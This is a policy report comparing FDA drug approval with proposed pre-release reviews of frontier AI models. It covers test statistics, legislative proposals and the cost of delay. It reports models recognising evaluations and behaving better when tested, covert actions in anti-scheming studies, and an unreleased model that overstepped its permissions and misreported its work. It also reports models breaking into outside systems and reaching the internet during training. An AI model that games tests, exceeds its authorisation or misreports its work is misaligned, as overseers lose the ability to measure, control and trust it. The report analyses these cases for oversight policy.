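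OpenAI had complained about the standard set-up before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. With OpenAI's harness, Sol solved all six levels. Outsiders can build harnesses too. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%, but the company is describing its own product, and the two scores may not come from the same games.

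Dangerous abilities depend on the test set-up, much as performance on puzzle games does. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that "with the right tools and access" GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems. A reviewer who tested the model without those tools might reasonably conclude that it lacked this ability.

Drug law also considers more than the molecule. Olanzapine had been on sale as a pill for years when its maker applied to sell the long-acting injection. The active ingredient was the same, but the FDA reviewed the injection separately and added the rule about observing patients after each dose. An AI regulator could similarly approve a combination of weights, tools and harness.

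A drug comes in a handful of forms, though, while thousands of companies may build their own software around one model. The regulator could test the most powerful set-up it can find and assume that somebody will use it. This is sensible, but if the claim about Opus 5 is even roughly right, an outside developer may find a much more powerful one after release. The regulator would then need to reopen its decision.

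### Changes agreed in advance

The FDA already regulates some AI software as medical devices, so it has had to decide how to handle retraining. Normally, a manufacturer must go back to the agency before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application and, if the FDA authorises it, can later make the planned changes without applying again.

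In its guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2024), the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the changes they intend to make and how they will collect data, retrain the software, test the new version and send out the update. It also asks them to assess the benefits and risks of the changes and explain how they will control the risks.

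Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from a new make of scanner, provided the new version finds at least 95% of the bleeds in a fixed set of scans and raises no more false alarms than the old one. If the company wants the software to look for tumours as well, it needs a new application, because the FDA expects changes made under the plan to keep the device's intended use the same.

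Something similar could work for routine updates to a frontier model. A developer might get permission in advance to train on newer data, as long as the update adds no tools and the new version passes an agreed set of tests. The regulator would not have to review every small change, and the developer would know beforehand which changes need another review.

This only partly solves the problem of changing products. The brain-scan software has one job, and its performance is fairly easy to measure. Passing the same tests twice reveals less about a general-purpose model, which may have changed in ways the tests don't cover. The FDA also wants a limited number of specific changes in each plan, whereas a large reinforcement learning run may produce abilities that nobody listed. And the plan covers changes by the manufacturer, while a frontier model's customers also make changes.

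### What a clean result can show

Once the regulator has decided which version to test, it has to decide how much testing is enough. Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 3,000 tests. If it fails with probability p each time, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^3,000. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with this result, statisticians usually set that chance to 5%:

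(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05

p ≈ 3/3,000 = 1 in 1,000

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. More generally, the rule of three says that if there are no failures in n independent cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. The limit of 3 escapes in 200,000 attempts in the invented filing for an RL run also came from this rule.

The true rate may be far below 1 in 1,000, or zero, but 3,000 clean results can't rule out a rate just under that limit. That rate would mean almost 1,000 injuries among a million patients, or almost 100,000 failures a day for a model that handles 100 million requests a day.

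AI developers have one advantage here, because testing a model is much cheaper than testing a drug on patients. A developer could run three million tests and bring the limit down to one in a million. But the calculation assumes that the cases are independent, that the tests resemble real use, and that the testers would notice any harm that mattered. These assumptions hold fairly well in a good drug trial but often fail in AI tests.

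Independence is the easiest assumption to break by accident. Three thousand patients have different bodies and histories, but 3,000 AI tests may consist of 30 scenarios, each worded in 100 slightly different ways. If a model's behaviour depended entirely on the scenario, the developer would have only 30 independent cases, and the limit would be about one in ten.

Usually the results within a scenario are only partly correlated. Survey statisticians have a formula for the effective number of cases:

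n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of tests, m is the number in each scenario, and r is the correlation between results in the same scenario. With 3,000 tests, 100 per scenario and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of tests is about 275. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 90.

Copying the model creates a related problem after release. If a drug has a one in 1,000 chance of injuring each patient, independently of the others, it will injure about 1,000 of a million patients, and probably between 940 and 1,060. A million copies of a model share the same weights and flaws. In the extreme case, there is a one in 1,000 chance that a particular event, such as a malicious message spreading online, makes every copy fail at once. The expected total is 1,000 in both cases, but hospitals can cope with 1,000 scattered injuries much more easily than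 society can cope with a million simultaneous failures.

Identical copies do have some benefits. A test result for one copy applies to all the others in the same set-up, whereas a drug that is safe for one person may harm another. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also correct a flaw in every copy at about the same time.

The assumption that tests resemble use fails when people deliberately attack the model. Patients generally don't look for ways to make a drug harm them, but someone who wants a model to help with a crime can keep trying different prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 works and the attempts are independent, a person who tries 5,000 has a better than 99% chance of finding one that works. That person can then publish the prompt, and a failure that was rare in testing becomes common in use. The average failure rate therefore matters less here than how much effort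 it takes to find a failure and how quickly the developer can respond.

Finally, a test can only count harms that somebody looks for. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug reviewers usually know which harms to look for. Liver damage, for instance, has been studied for decades, and there are standard blood tests for it. For AI, people may not be able to list the possible harms, let alone put probabilities on them. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI tests with the stress tests that financial institutions went through before the 2008 crisis. Those stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

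Drug trials have some protection against surprises, because investigators must report every serious injury, and a death or a hospital stay is hard to miss. An automated AI test may record only whether the model showed the bad behaviour the test was designed to detect. Developers can also have people and other models read the transcripts for anything strange, but this would not reveal harms that appear only after millions of people start using the model.

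### Models that recognise a test

More tests don't help much if the model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. Patients in a drug trial can also behave differently if they know which treatment they are getting, so investigators often hide it from them, but the drug itself can't respond to being in a trial.

Cars are a closer comparison. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. Engineers had programmed this deliberately, but a language model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, since its training data include many descriptions of AI tests.

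In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, which is the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both people and models did better when the transcript showed an agent using tools than when it showed an ordinary chat.

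In that study, the researchers asked the models to look for tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports how often the model said, without being asked, that it might be in a test. Another AI system played users and invented situations that might tempt Sonnet 4.5 to misbehave. Sonnet 4.5 made such a remark in about 13% of the transcripts. When Anthropic suppressed internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model behaved worse in some cases.

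Other evidence also suggests that a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. The rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test. But the model often mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests.

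By early 2026, the problem had stopped one assessment. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research tested an early version and found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without a lot more work.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, got somewhat better results later that year. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and confirmed no cases of sabotage. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 was less likely than Sonnet 4.5 to mention that it was being tested. But both could tell tests from real use when asked directly, so a model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed one. The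 institute also built a coding environment realistic enough that the models could not reliably tell its transcripts from records of real work. More realistic tests can therefore reduce the problem, at least until models get better at spotting them.

A larger sample does not correct for a model that recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations that it believes are real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 2% of tests. Running a thousand times as many tests would measure that 2% very precisely, but it would still be a fifth of the true rate. If the model recognised every test, testers would see no misbehaviour, and the rule of three would give a very low upper limit even though the rate in use was still 10%.

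A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere, so evaluation awareness doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Bad behaviour in a test is still a concern. A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. The Claude models that broke into three real organisations behaved as though they were still in a simulated exercise. A regulator should therefore give more weight to records of real use, and to safeguards that would work whatever the model believes about its situation, than to tests alone.

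### Benefits and risks without a stated use

Deciding whether a product is acceptable takes more than an accurate measurement of its risk. The FDA judges a drug for the use on its label, and side effects acceptable in a drug for a deadly cancer may not be acceptable in one for headaches.

A general-purpose model has no single use to put on a label. The same skill at finding security flaws helps one person repair a hospital's computers and another break into them. The people who benefit may also differ from the people at risk, so a satisfied user's experience is weak evidence that the risk to everyone else is worth it.

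A regulator could weigh the benefits and risks of particular uses, such as writing up doctors' notes, and approve each one separately. This would suit a product built for one purpose. But a general assistant would give the regulator a huge number of uses to consider, and its developer could not easily restrict customers to the approved ones.

Alternatively, the regulator could set limits on a few severe dangers, such as help with building a biological weapon, and leave ordinary benefits to the market. This is much more practical, but it differs from the FDA's judgement of a drug because a very useful model and a useless one would have to meet the same limit. The regulator would also need to keep the dangers in proportion. Carpenter and Ezell warn that the ability to imagine the end of the world does not justify the strictest possible rule, and that reviewers should consider how people would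 respond to a threat.

Without a stated use, it is also hard to decide which test results should count most. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-6 Astra respected more safety restrictions overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in a simulation, reaching a target through software or services it relies on. Both findings can be true, and someone choosing a model to answer letters might reasonably prefer Astra, while someone planning to let it act freely on a company's network should worry about the simulated attacks.

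### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced a version of this trade-off with its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had designed to handle harder tasks with less human help. The company planned to release it in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not release the model.

24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did better than earlier models at writing and at complex tasks without human intervention. Mint adds that it was less "lazy", or less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. But it also overstepped its permissions, misreported its work, and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe.

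Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). She also criticised how it reported its work to users. The press accounts don't include failure rates or OpenAI's threshold, so outsiders can't judge from them how far the model fell short or whether the threshold was appropriate.

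If GPT-6.1 Astra had been a drug, deciding not to sell it would have removed most of the danger, since anyone is unlikely to steal a failed drug. Companies can sometimes revive a failed drug, as with thalidomide, which the FDA approved in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict rules to prevent use in pregnancy. But thalidomide was still the same molecule, with the same known danger to a fetus, and it had no effect on anyone while it was in storage.

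A withheld model can keep changing. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but 24 Chasa reports that the company plans to use the underlying base model to create future GPT-6 models, and Origo reports that the company may use the base for further training. This may be sensible, since further training could remove the faults, but a later model could also inherit a fault in a form that is harder to detect.

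The scope of a regulator's refusal therefore matters a good deal. If the regulator refused only the finished version, the developer could train the model slightly more and present it as a new product. If the regulator refused the base model and everything made from it, the refusal might block the work needed to fix the problem. A reasonable compromise would be to let the developer continue training under the conditions of its permission to experiment, but require it to disclose the refusal when it applied to release a descendant.

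A model can also do harm while it is still in development, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased model that played a key role in the attack. Rai mentions an experimental model that accessed an Australian health system's database. Mint reports that when a model in training reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the company did not stop the run until about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said that model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

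Deactivating a model stops the developer from using it, but a thief with a copy of the weights could still run it, fine-tune it to remove its safeguards, or give it tools that the developer had withheld. Stolen weights, like published ones, can't be recalled. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* reports that in 2025 Altman delayed a model that OpenAI meant to publish for anyone to download, explaining that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back".

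When the FDA refuses to approve a drug, it doesn't usually need to worry about theft of the remaining supply. A regulator that blocked a company from releasing a frontier model would also have to decide who inside the company could use the model, what they could connect it to, and whether the company must delete the weights or, if not, how securely it must store them.

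## Proposed AI gates and the cost of delay

Under most proposals for an AI gate, a reviewer would examine the model shortly before release. Until then, the developer could decide for itself whether to train the model and use it internally. The proposals differ on what triggers the review, what happens if the reviewer runs out of time, and who can order the developer to stop.

### Early proposals modelled on the FDA

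*Safe before sale* (2023), a paper by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, was one of the first detailed attempts to adapt the FDA's methods to AI. It covers the FDA's rules for medical devices and software as well as drugs. Under the proposal, developers would have to prove that their models were safe, regulators would see the evidence directly, and scrutiny would continue for as long as a model was in use. Regulators would be told about large training runs in advance, but the main approval gate would come later, before a product reached the market.

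Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) went further, proposing that developers need a Training Authorization before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. To get one, a developer would describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how the model's abilities would develop, and show that it had taken agreed security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. A model that met every requirement would get a deployment card stating where and how the developer could use it.

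This scheme borrows mainly from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs. The regulator must give approval before training and again before release, so the work cannot proceed if the regulator does not respond. Salvador also lists unsanctioned deployment, including deployment inside the company, among the main obstacles to enforcement.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, published lessons from the FDA in 2024 but did not propose a particular gate. It concluded that the FDA has the most leverage before a product goes on sale, because the company can't earn anything from the product until the reviewers are satisfied. It also valued the information that review forces companies to produce, and thought regulators should ask both whether an AI product works and whether it is safe.

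### The voluntary 30 days

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of hacking ability. Developers can ask about a model still under development, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".

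The 30 days therefore come before a limited preview, and the public release may be much later. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group, reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14.

All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create mandatory licensing. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, said "there will not be an FDA for AI", according to TechCentral.

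A developer that ignored the review might still face government restrictions. In June, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the commerce secretary placed both models under export controls, and Anthropic had to disable them worldwide. The shutdown lasted two weeks according to TechCentral and 19 days according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, considers the voluntary framework a licensing regime in practice.

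The order does not specify what happens after the 30 days. De Mooy wants a fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model. To restrict it for longer, officials would have to name the law that allows it and explain their reasons in writing, and the developer could appeal. This is similar to the IND process, which grants permission by default and allows a hold only on stated grounds, though De Mooy would apply it to release.

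### A standards body, an agency and emergency orders

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed a different reviewer, a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the brokerage industry funds and the government supervises. A model would count as frontier-class if it scored highly enough on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the American market.

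Hassabis doesn't say what would happen if the body failed to finish a compulsory review, but if a model must pass the review, it would presumably have to wait. He says the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough. That would affect training, but he doesn't say whether the body could force an unwilling company to take part.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes the FAA as his model and argues that the law should let the government block or reverse the release of a dangerous system. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay is looser than the pre-release certification of each model that his proposal seems to call for.

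It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test for four dangers (biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three), publish the results and regularly hire an outside evaluator. In the main option for enforcement, an agency could act if:

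- the company had not completed or published the required reports;
- the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked time or access;
- the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards on.

The agency could then fine the company, forbid it to deploy further covered models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. The agency might have to go to court first. A developer that had completed the required paperwork, and whose evaluator had found no such risk, could release a model without waiting for anyone's approval. Anthropic's proposal is therefore closer to a clinical hold than to marketing approval, except that it applies to deployment.

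OpenAI's blueprint gives outsiders less power. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out that the blueprint's evaluator cannot block deployment. Inside the company, OpenAI runs its own gate, which goes further than the documentation it recommends for RL runs. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, describes an alignment test that Astra had to go through before wider internal use.

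The broadest current proposal comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* counts internal use as deployment, because a model can become dangerous before the public can use it. The rules would apply to any company that has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and has begun a run intended to use at least 10²⁶ operations. Government examiners would check the company's safety practices against federal standards. The company would also report every quarter how much of its research was done by AI.

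Under ARI's proposal, senior officials could halt a model's development, internal use or release in an emergency. The order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. A company could outlast it much more easily than an FDA hold, which lasts until the agency is satisfied. The order could still stop training, without requiring every developer to get permission first.

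### Hinton's proposal and the bills in Congress

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made the simplest version of the drug comparison on a podcast in autumn 2026. Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’* quotes him saying that a drug company has to convince the FDA and do "about a billion dollars worth of work", which "seems like the very least we should have for AI". Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* reports that he wants companies to prove to a federal regulator that their products are safe before releasing them to the public.

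In November, Hinton proposed an international authority that would weigh a model's expected benefits against its possible harms before it went on the market, according to Libnanews' *AI*. His proposal resembles marketing approval for drugs but has no equivalent of the IND, even though one of the incidents behind the current alarm, the attack on Hugging Face, happened before any release.

Congress has considered several weaker gates. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted the power to block unsafe models and a legal duty of care for AI companies. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that included a federal role in testing (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, Roll Call, 2026).

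The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced on 10 November, comes closest to an IND's default. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations, but could deploy the model if the government missed its deadline.

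Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, has no gate, but it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system after a serious incident. Companies that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied.

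None of these bills had become law by the beginning of December. The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. A binding gate before 2029 therefore seems unlikely unless Trump changes his mind or another incident leads enough Republicans to vote for an override.

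| Proposal | Gate and trigger | If the reviewer stays silent | Who can stop work | Reach into training or internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein and Dunlop | Before sale, depending on risk | The product waits | The regulator | Notice of large training runs |
| Salvador | Before training and before release, above a computing threshold | The work waits | The regulator | Training needs permission |
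| Executive Order 14409 | Before release to trusted partners, after a classified hacking test | The developer may proceed | Nobody, under the order itself | Developers may ask about models under development |
| Hassabis | Before release, above benchmark scores | Unstated; the model probably waits once a pass is compulsory | The standards body, for release | A possible coordinated slowdown |
| Anthropic | Reports and outside evaluation, above computing and spending thresholds | The developer may proceed | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Reports cover riskier internal models; remedies apply to deployment |
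| ARI | Continuing examination, above computing and spending thresholds | The developer may proceed | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court | Both |
| Hinton | Before public release | The product waits | The regulator | Neither |
| American AI Security Act | Before release or major redeployment, for models the rules cover | The developer may proceed | The NSA, through its recommendations | No gate on training |
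| AI Kill Switch Act | None; a serious incident triggers the power | The developer may proceed | The Department of Homeland Security | Neither, unless the system is also on offer to others |

Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, describes proposals to reverse the usual order, so that a model would spend three to nine months in public use before its developer could use it for internal research. The aim is to stop a company from secretly using its best model to build a better one. Lorica is sceptical, because ordinary public use may never reveal what a model would do with a laboratory's research tools. He prefers a requirement to evaluate internal models before they are used to build their successors, but doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough.

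### The argument from delay

Critics of these proposals usually start from the FDA's record. Their argument has three premises:

1. Review postpones useful products, and people lose the benefits while they wait.
2. The public blames regulators more for harm they allowed than for benefits they delayed, so regulators will be too cautious.
3. Companies can move their work to countries with lighter rules.

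Therefore, the critics conclude, a mandatory gate would do more harm than good.

Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, technology analysts who favour light regulation, applied this reasoning to AI in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023). They expect licensing to be slow and expensive, to protect large companies that can afford the lawyers, and to weaken America against foreign rivals. Writers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, have long made a similar case about drugs, and some would replace the FDA's veto with voluntary certification.

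The three premises show only that a gate has drawbacks. To reach the conclusion, the critics also have to show that those drawbacks outweigh the harm the gate prevents. The best-known attempt to compare the two for drugs is more than 50 years old.

### What drug studies found

The economist Sam Peltzman studied the 1962 amendments in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). The number of drugs with new active ingredients reaching the American market fell from slightly more than 40 in a typical year before 1962 to an average of about 16 afterwards. Peltzman estimated how many would have appeared if innovation had kept following the size of the market, and concluded that the law accounted for essentially the whole fall.

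He then estimated what patients had lost. If a patient would pay $10 for a drug that costs $6, economists count the remaining $4 as the patient's gain. Peltzman added up these gains for the missing drugs, then subtracted the money patients saved by not buying useless drugs. He found little sign that the law had mainly kept out useless drugs, and estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

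Later researchers questioned how much of the decline was due to the law. The number of new drugs had started falling before 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. From the early to the late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the United States would otherwise have had the same decline as Britain, American regulation roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug. That is a large effect, but much of the decline would still be due to other causes, such as companies having already found the easier drugs.

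Some missing or delayed drugs also matter more than others. Dranove and Meltzer (1994) found that more important drugs tended to reach the market sooner, partly because companies and regulators gave them priority. Counting new drugs therefore probably overstates the loss to patients.

A 1992 law provides better evidence about review time itself. Congress let the FDA charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and commit to deadlines, and review times fell by roughly half over the decade. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster access saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. For an extreme upper limit on the harm, they attributed every later safety withdrawal to the change and got 56,000 years of life lost. This supports the first premise, but it also suggests that paying for more reviewers can reduce delay without removing the gate.

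Deadlines may also cause harm. Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, reported with two colleagues in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems afterwards. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and Carpenter's team published corrections but stood by the main result. If they are right, reviewers make more mistakes when rushing to meet a deadline, and any 30-day AI review could carry the same risk.

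None of these studies separates the two permissions cleanly. The 1962 law tightened both, so Peltzman's missing drugs might have died at either stage.

His method is also a poor fit for AI because it counts only the gains and losses of the people who buy drugs. If a new model helps its users but lets someone attack a hospital, the users' willingness to pay doesn't measure the hospital's loss. On the other hand, AI users lose less from a short delay than many patients do, because they can usually keep using the previous model, while a patient with an untreatable disease may have nothing else to take.

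### Who gets the blame

Some good anecdotal evidence supports the second premise. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, complained that Congress had held countless hearings about drugs the agency had approved but, as far as he could find, none about its failure to approve one. Patients harmed by a drug can identify themselves, but patients who die waiting for one usually never learn that it would have saved them.

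Patients can find out that a delay is keeping drugs from them. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to drugs, and the agency created accelerated approval four years later. More recently, members of Congress criticised the FDA's biologics centre for using clinical holds to gain time.

The balance of blame may be different again in AI. When a review delays a model, the first to lose is a rich company that knows exactly what the delay costs and employs lobbyists. The dispute over 14, 30 or 90 days suggests that officials hear such companies' complaints. The people a bad release would harm don't yet know who they are. An AI regulator might therefore be too lenient until the first disaster, then become too strict.

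Amodei accepts the critics' case about drugs but rejects it for AI. He worries that medicines discovered with AI's help will overwhelm drug regulators, whose process takes seven or eight years for a typical candidate. He wants regulators to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments. His positions on drugs and AI are compatible if AI makes new medicines more predictable while AI models remain hard to predict. But someone who shares his view of drug regulators should explain why an AI regulator would stay fast.

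### Early trials in China and Australia

The third premise looks well supported. China overtook the United States in its share of the world's Phase 1 trials in 2021, and American biotech companies often run their first trials in Australia. It is much less clear that the FDA's 30-day wait led companies to run trials abroad.

Since 2018, China has also let a trial begin if its regulator does not object within a standard period of 60 working days, or about 12 weeks. It introduced a 30-working-day route for selected innovative drugs only in 2025. China therefore passed the United States while making companies wait roughly three times as long after filing. It has large hospitals, many patients, lower costs and a fast-growing domestic industry. Lighter rules probably also explain part of the growth, because Chinese hospitals can run some early studies with ethics approval alone, and companies use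 these to get human data before a formal trial.

Under Australia's notification scheme, a trial takes five or six weeks to reach the first dose, which is no faster on paper than the 30-day IND review. Sponsors save time earlier, because they don't have to prepare a full IND. Small companies can also get a refund of up to 43.5% of their eligible research spending from the Australian government. The consultancy Frontier Economics estimated that trials there cost 28% less than American ones before tax incentives and about 60% less after them. Australian trial companies like to quote these figures, so they may overstate the savings.

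A drug trial is also easier to move abroad than a frontier training run. A company can test a pill on 40 volunteers in Melbourne and use the results to support an American application, because the FDA accepts sound foreign data. A frontier training run needs a huge datacentre, many chips and reliable electricity. Companies can set these up abroad, and some already do, but it takes years and leaves them dependent on another government.

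Whether a developer can avoid a gate by moving abroad also depends on what the gate covers. Hassabis would apply his tests to any frontier model sold in the United States, wherever it was trained, so moving the datacentre wouldn't help. A gate on training inside the United States would give a developer more reason to leave. The regulator could reduce that incentive by barring a model from the American market unless its training had met equivalent rules, much as the FDA can refuse data from a badly run foreign trial.

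Neither approach controls a foreign company that doesn't need American customers. TechCentral points out that Hassabis doesn't explain how the body he proposes would make Chinese developers submit their models. This weakens the case for any national gate, but it doesn't justify letting American companies take risks with other people's computers, especially since most of the incidents so far have come from American laboratories.

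Lehane, who warns against driving innovation overseas, answers the competition argument in another way, arguing that being technically ahead won't help the United States much if people don't trust AI enough to use it. The FDA helps drug companies earn this kind of trust, since doctors prescribe new medicines partly because someone outside the company has checked them.

### Whether permission by default weakens the argument

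An IND-type gate seems to answer the critics in part, because a slow regulator can't hold up a trial just by doing nothing. Their first premise then applies mainly to the work a company does before filing and to cases where the regulator objects. Their second premise also loses some force, because an anxious official can't delay simply by withholding approval and asking for more, but has to find a ground for objecting and defend it. The FDA's holds show, though, that a hurried reviewer can nearly always cite missing information as a ground.

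The position of the gate can cancel this advantage. A wait before release delays each model, but the developer can work on the next one in the meantime, whereas a wait before training or internal use can slow everything that follows.

Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days. If it had to wait 30 days before training, 30 before internal use and 30 before release, and could do no useful work while waiting, each model would take 210 days. In two years, the company would finish three models instead of six. If only the wait before release applied, and work on the next model continued, the company would still finish six but release each one 30 days later. A single 30-day review before training might add almost no delay if it ran while engineers were preparing the data and chips.

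An AI gate that copied the IND would avoid most of this, because developers would wait once at the start of a programme and file amendments afterwards. The delay argument applies more strongly to a gate that stopped work before every training run, as Salvador's would, than the drug comparison suggests.

Requiring full marketing approval would be worse for AI than for drugs. The FDA's usual goal for reviewing a new active ingredient is ten months, and the same company would have finished two more models by then. A drug sells for many years after approval, but a model that waited ten months might already be obsolete. Most models would not sell for long enough to make it easy to recover the money spent on Hinton's billion dollars of work.

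The third premise applies to both kinds of gate. Early trials moved abroad even though the United States permits them by default, because preparing an IND is costly and other countries offer money. A developer might likewise leave to avoid the filing requirements, even if the regulator never objects.

The argument about delay is a good reason to avoid repeated waits and approval processes with no deadline. It is a fairly weak objection to one short review with a deadline, provided the reviewers can do something useful in that time.

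### What a 30-day review would need

An FDA reviewer mostly reads results the company has produced. In most of these proposals, an AI reviewer would also test the model, and there is less agreement on how to do that. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that there is no settled science of testing frontier models and that people who can test them well increasingly work for private companies.

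The following estimate uses invented numbers. A review assigns eight testers to each of the four dangers in Anthropic's framework. Six engineers run the model and build harnesses that bring out its full abilities, and twelve other people read transcripts, check security and write the decision. In total, the review takes 50 people 30 days. If they collect 3,000 long transcripts and a person spends half an hour on each, the reading occupies about nine of them for the whole month. Automated readers could help, but people would have to check their work.

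If developers submit 24 models a year, about two are under review at any one time, so the regulator needs 100 people on average. Submissions won't be evenly spaced. Even if their timing were random, five or more models would be under review about 5% of the time, and competitors often release in clusters. Reviewing four models at once would take 200 people. Reviews of training runs and internal use would require additional staff.

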